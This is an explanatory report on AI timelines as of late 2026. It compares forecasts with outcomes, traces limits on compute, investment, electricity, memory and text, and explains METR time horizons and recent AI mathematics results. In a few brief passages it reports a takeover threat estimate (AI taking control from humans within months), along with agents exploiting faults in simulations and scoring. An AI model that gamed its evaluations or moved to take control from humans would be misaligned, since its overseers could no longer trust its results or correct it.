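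By spring 2026, however, superforecasters no longer expected the slowest progress. In LEAP forecasts from April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Over the preceding nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, so they seem to have learned from their earlier errors.

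One of Todd's examples is a little less dramatic when checked against LEAP's figures. The three hours he attributes to most forecasters was the public's median for the end of 2026, while experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. In May the evaluation group METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of the expert and superforecaster figures. Still, nearly all the progress that forecasters had expected by December had happened before their survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems by 2030. By Todd's figure, AI was at 53% before 2026 began.

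AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. A median thirty years away still allows some chance of a much earlier solution, but hardly anyone came close. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he thought that solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new insights.

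Other forecasts of the same event look better, partly because the questions differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public prediction platform Metaculus, requires the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Journals can take years to publish a major proof, so AI could solve a problem long before the solution meets that requirement.

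Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have been unstable as well as too cautious. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for it moved from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed, and that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field, though respondents still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

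"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong, though. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The medians were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against a result of 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 against 1.13, where 1 is the score of human experts). They were too low on computer use and much too low on cybersecurity, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software (88% against 80.9%). The forecasters were mostly young AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Timing also helped them somewhat. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on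 FrontierMath while the survey was open, already above the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025.

### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders works only in some cases. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and judged only one correct, the olympiad gold medal. In the other four, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot give a reliable success rate, but three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies.

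In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later the actual figure was closer to 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that went into use, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. Todd's rule would extend the deadline to September 2026. By then AI was writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, so his forecast was about a year too early for them and wrong for the world's programmers overall.

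The rule seems to work for predicting what a model can do in a laboratory. It is much less reliable for predicting what hospitals and offices will do with the model, because they also have to buy it, check it and reorganise work around it.

### How *AI 2027* has tracked so far

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how coding becomes fully automated and superintelligence follows, all by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their single most likely year for superintelligence, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Readers often take the scenario as a prediction that it will arrive in 2027. In a similar scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

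In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts by estimating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. In February the overall score was about 0.65, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. They also found that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025.

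In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between the 21st and 33rd months after publication. At 0.65 of the scenario's overall pace, this stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the overall pace at 0.7 to 0.9 of the scenario's. By the same arithmetic, the stage would then start earlier, between March and October 2027.

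The forecasters have an interest in judging their own work favourably, but an outsider reached a similar result. Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, estimated until recently that the world was moving at about 70% of the scenario's pace. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an assessment by MIT Technology Review, reports that the scenario did well on revenue, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, and badly on society, the economy and regulation. The linguist Emily Bender has called it "Big Tech fan fiction". That is a fair criticism of the plot, in which a fictional company races a Chinese rival, but a much less fair one of the numerical forecasts.

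In November 2026 the scenario's forecasters concluded, mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Eli Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months before, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of so large an effect by November below 4%. Their dates for later milestones have also moved a great deal. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 in February and November 2027 by August. Lifland's median for the same milestone in August was January 2030, but he was very uncertain, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

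### From benchmarks to AGI

There is little sign so far that people who forecast benchmarks accurately will also forecast AGI accurately, which limits how much a good record on benchmarks should count. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

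People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it much later often agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well high scores predict performance on real work. Benchmarks need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and much research has neither. Both expected scores to rise rapidly, so a rapid rise cannot settle their disagreement.

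Economic evidence supports the sceptics better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. We would expect this if AGI were far off, but also if capable systems arrived quickly and businesses took years to adopt them. It is therefore stronger evidence against predictions of immediate upheaval than against an early date for AGI.

Revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain, because customers pay for results. The AI Digest forecasters already expected AI to transform the world within a few years, yet they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion, though that is still only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

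The record therefore justifies moving forecasts of measurable abilities earlier and distrusting anyone who said in 2024 that AI was about to stall. It does not show how to convert test scores into a date for AGI. It also justifies more humility about individual forecasts, since most individual participants in the 2022 tournament did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Where forecasters stand now

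Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in the autumn of 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, largely because of what happened in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little below 50%, and complains that many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take control from humans within six to twelve months.

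The people who build AI expect it to be more capable by 2030 than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own job by 2030.

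LEAP's experts gave much later dates, but for a high threshold. AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the desk-based tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts answered in April and May, before the summer's advances in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic.

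Sceptics rarely make dated claims, so the few they make are useful. The forum essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes one in its title, and readers will be able to check it in just over three years.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems take control from humans | Possible within 6–12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 |
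| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | At least equal to the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | By 2030 |
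| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI alone solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same as above | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
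| *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* | AGI | Not by 1 January 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AGI | Several decades away |

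## Working out whether computing power, money and data can keep growing

Forecasters can also start from what goes into AI systems instead of from test scores. They estimate how fast computing power and spending have been growing and algorithms improving, project those rates forward, and look for anything that might stop them. Outsiders can check much of the forecast in advance, because companies report their spending and chip sales and a very large data centre takes about two years to build. It is harder to predict how capable the AI systems built with these inputs will be.

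### Multiplying the growth rates

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. If this growth continues, effective compute will be 100,000 times larger in five years and 10 billion times larger in ten.

Errors in the estimated growth rate compound in the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress that range from roughly three to four times a year, but Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of six times. Using six instead of three would double the yearly growth factor and make the ten-year total 1,024 times larger.

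If investment stopped growing, hardware and algorithms alone would give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. Even that assumes researchers would keep improving algorithms as fast as before without a growing supply of compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, algorithmic efficiency *A* and experimental compute *E* settle into the relation

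growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Here λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and the growth rates are logarithmic. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute has been growing by a factor of 3.75 a year (1.5 × 2.5, with the 2.5 coming from rising investment) and efficiency by a factor of 3. If investment stayed flat, compute would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year, which is 31% of the old logarithmic rate. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and effective compute by a factor of about 2.1.

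| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10× | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| Investment is flat, algorithms keep their pace | 4.5× | 1,800× | 3.4 million× |
| Investment is flat, algorithms slow with compute | 2.1× | 41× | 1,700× |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because the model leaves out research labour. If AI systems took over much of the research, algorithms might improve quickly even with few new chips.

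Genewein and colleagues also estimate how the cost of a fixed workload would fall, conservatively assuming that better hardware and algorithms together make it four times cheaper each year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years ($1 billion ÷ 4⁶), about $15,000 after eight and about $954 after ten. Prices for reaching a fixed benchmark score have lately fallen faster than this, partly because suppliers compete. So even if the best systems stopped improving, workloads that only a rich laboratory can afford now could become cheap within a decade.

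### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. For pretraining, a common form is

*L* = *L*₀ + *kC*^(−α)

*L* is the average prediction penalty, *C* is compute, and *k* and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. *L*₀ is the penalty that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. If α is 0.05, roughly the value in early studies of language models, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the avoidable penalty (*L* − *L*₀), and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the avoidable penalty takes a millionfold increase in compute, or six years of growth at tenfold per year.

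A small fall in the penalty can accompany a large gain in useful ability, so the formula does not by itself imply slow progress. But some problems need far more compute for each small improvement. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs about 35 times as much compute to look one move further ahead. If compute grew tenfold each year, the program could look one more move ahead every year and a half. Strong chess programs instead use better ways of choosing which moves to examine, and Genewein and colleagues argue that most breakthroughs come from such gains in search efficiency.

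How fast ability seems to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading language models has grown exponentially, by a factor of five each year since 2020. METR's time horizon, unlike Epoch AI's index, grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months.

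Whitfill and colleagues explain the second pattern with a power law. In their model, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened slightly at the top. The researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

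They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them would come after the slowdown.

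Increasing size alone has also disappointed in a commercial model. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a letdown in early 2025, and an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each version being roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Progress continued because developers found other uses for compute, chiefly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

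### Money

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). That is growth of about 70% a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for these four companies and Oracle combined. Epoch AI also found that the five companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, was growing by 23% a year. Extending both trends from data up to early 2026, it calculated that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of that year.

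By the end of October, Big Tech was spending more on AI than it brought in, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend for the company implied. Meta still has money, with more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it, and Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported these results.

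Analysts already expect growth to slow. Their consensus, according to S&P Global (2026), is that the five largest spenders will put another $5.3 trillion into capital spending by 2030. If Chang's four companies kept increasing their spending by 70% a year, they alone would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, around 5% of world output, and more than $13 trillion from 2026 to 2030. S&P Global thinks the main risk is that companies will move from cash to debt before returns justify the investment, though it thinks the build-out's financing is still not as fragile as that of the dot-com boom.

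Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*, reported in July that those returns have started to appear. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Revenue that grows faster than spending can eventually cover it, but AI revenue started from a much smaller base. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current leading training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at $1–10 billion. It warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, which would make further progress more dependent on algorithms.

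Individual laboratories can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require worldwide capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

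Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs, because one that lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers train on more chips at once.

### Electricity, chips and memory

Stargate, a data-centre campus in Texas for OpenAI, will draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes use. OpenAI's total capacity tripled in 2025 to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The insurance broker Howden calculates that power to data centres has risen by 19% a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has risen by 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). To keep their share of the grid at its 2025 level of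 5%, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid by 2030, which Howden considers unlikely.

Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America generates enough electricity but has trouble getting it to where data centres need it. New lines and connections take years to plan. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50–60% of data-centre projects will probably miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules. Local opposition adds to the delay, and in November voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Technology companies are responding by building their own gas plants. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a campus can pay a high price for power rather than leave the chips idle, so electricity seems more likely to delay growth by a year or two than to end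 it.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, but a site would need about 6 million by then to keep up with the trend. That may be an early sign of slower growth, although developers can spread a training run over several sites.

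The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance every year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7 times a year, well below Genewein and colleagues' ten-year average of 2.5. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, the industry's effective compute would be growing about 7.5 times a year instead of 11.25.

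Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expanding capacity in 2026, and that customers still wanted more. The supply of memory looks tighter. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns the memory maker SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and capacity to double in five years. That is growth of only about 15% a year. AI companies can get more memory by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but only until they have most of the supply.

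Memory matters so much because a chip must reread a model's parameters from memory for every step of its answer. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in half a byte each, the chip must move 500 gigabytes per step. It can serve many users in one step, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation or task, and these records are very long for agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the stock of two of Nvidia's latest chip types at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in total, could produce 20 billion tokens a second when answering short requests, but only 500 million when the requests are sixteen times as long.

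Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about 10-fold, though its measures of demand are rough. Prices also reflect the scarcity. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after falling by about 30% a year. Laboratories use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so strong demand brings in money for the next model but leaves less compute to train it.

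### Running out of human text

Scaling laws also describe how much text a model needs. For a given amount of compute, developers can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. DeepMind's Chinchilla, released in 2022, outperformed larger models trained on too little text, and the lesson was to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. Since pretraining compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the text. If pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, developers would need about 2.2 times as much text each year, or eleven times as much after three years, and people do not write that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Better filtering and other material such as video may delay this.

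Developers can use one model to write *synthetic data* for training the next. This risks *model collapse*, in which rare material disappears over successive generations. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text. If a model that has learned this perfectly writes a thousand words, the chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a second model trained only on that output can't learn the word, and neither can its successors. Unusual facts and styles disappear in the same way. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* by training a series of language models, each on the previous one's output. The later models produced nonsense.

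But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that errors stopped accumulating when each generation kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it. Collapse is therefore a risk when developers discard the human text. Even without collapse, though, a model may learn nothing new from its predecessor's text unless something outside the predecessor corrects its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning in simulated environments can supply that correction because the environment shows whether an agent's attempt worked. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year, training on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data has begun to use at least as much compute as general pretraining. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without such training, which supports the investment. But people or other models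 must first build the environments, and agents still struggle to make sound decisions in interactive settings. An agent may also learn to exploit faults in the simulation that do not exist in the real world.

Developers can also train a new model on solutions that an earlier one generated, keeping only those that pass an automatic check. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Mathematics suits the method almost as well, because software can check a formal proof line by line, and AI systems have now produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. The method is weaker for business strategy or the choice of a research direction, which no program can reliably grade. It also fails when a model never solves a problem, because there is no correct solution to learn from. But if the model succeeds once in a thousand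 attempts, developers can get a solution by running a few thousand, so where answers can be checked automatically, a shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of compute.

### How many more years

Text will probably run short before 2030, but the shortage matters less than it would have when developers relied mainly on pretraining. Electricity and memory are already delaying projects and raising costs. Money will probably be the first input whose growth slows decisively. The largest investors have used up their spare cash flow, and if their spending keeps growing by 70% a year, it will reach trillions of dollars annually before the decade ends. Leading laboratories can probably postpone the effect on themselves until about 2028 by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

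Growth of around tenfold a year therefore looks plausible for two more years, which would multiply the leading laboratories' effective compute by 100 by the end of 2028. If growth then fell to the industry's present rate of 7.5 times a year, the total increase by the end of 2030 would be about 6,000 times. If spending stayed flat and algorithms improved more slowly, growth would fall to 2.1 times a year and the total would be about 400 times. Unbroken tenfold growth would give 10,000. The slowdown could come as early as 2027 if investors lost confidence, or later if AI greatly sped up algorithmic research or economic growth. Even with flat spending, companies would add more and better chips every year, so progress would slow but not stop.

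## Comparing present systems with the target

The leading models of late 2026 can do a good deal of routine office work on an ordinary computer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, install and test software, and fix problems that appear on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

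The leading models differ in their strengths. Lee breaks down Epoch AI's capability index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The overall index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-point gap equals two or three months of progress.

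An index of this kind ranks models against one another but does not show how they compare with people. Most forecasters make that comparison using METR's time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Until November 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest involved looking up a fact, and harder ones included training a small AI model. Each task had written instructions and a program that scored the result.

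METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the result is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

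The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a fault in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, a model with even odds on eight-hour tasks has odds of two to one on four-hour tasks and four to one on two-hour tasks. Odds of four to one are a probability of 80%, so this model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours.

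The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work without supervision. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an employee who knows the project.

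### The latest values, and why they are uncertain

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
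| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | Not given in press reports |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the fifth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025.

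The ranges widen toward the bottom of the table because the suite had few tasks hard enough for those models. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can move the crossing a long way. Human times were also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

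The November suite adds much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates. Measuring these times would require paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task, and some of the experts would fail.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

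Nguyen and Fithian found that tenfold increases in time horizon can differ greatly in difficulty, a problem that better timing would not solve. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with the human times. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and thirty minutes, but it rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Nobody has yet measured enough tasks to know which of these the step from one week to ten will resemble.

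### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, AI has gone from school competitions to famous open problems in about two years. *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives part of the sequence. Early in 2026, AI proved a number of minor conjectures. In May it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* dots on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI released ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which by Patel's account took 88 hours, and Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

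Two more results came in November. One was a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the other, a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI found on 23 November.

VP ≠ VNP is about two quantities, the determinant and the permanent. Both are built from products formed by picking one number from each row of a square table, with no two in the same column, and multiplying the picks together. The permanent is the sum of all possible products of this kind, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. For the determinant, the minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent, meaning one in which the number of additions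 and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Both companies' proofs came with versions that the program Lean can check line by line.

Patel attributes AI's successes to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He grants that progress has been skewed toward results such as counterexamples, where a single construction settles the question. The unit distance result fits that description. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, which came ten days after his essay, fits it much less well because it has to rule out every possible method of calculation, including ones nobody has thought of.

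Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, took a harsher view of the summer's results, arguing in a September opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition that the mathematics was less novel than it looked (*主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender, 2026). Their claim is hard to maintain after November, since specialists had worked on both problems for decades.

In all these cases, though, people had already stated the problem precisely and agreed that it was worth solving.

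### Whether mathematics previews AI research

Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theories. AI companies want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models more capable, even if no one can explain why it works. Working through thousands of small, well-defined ideas would therefore be much more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics.

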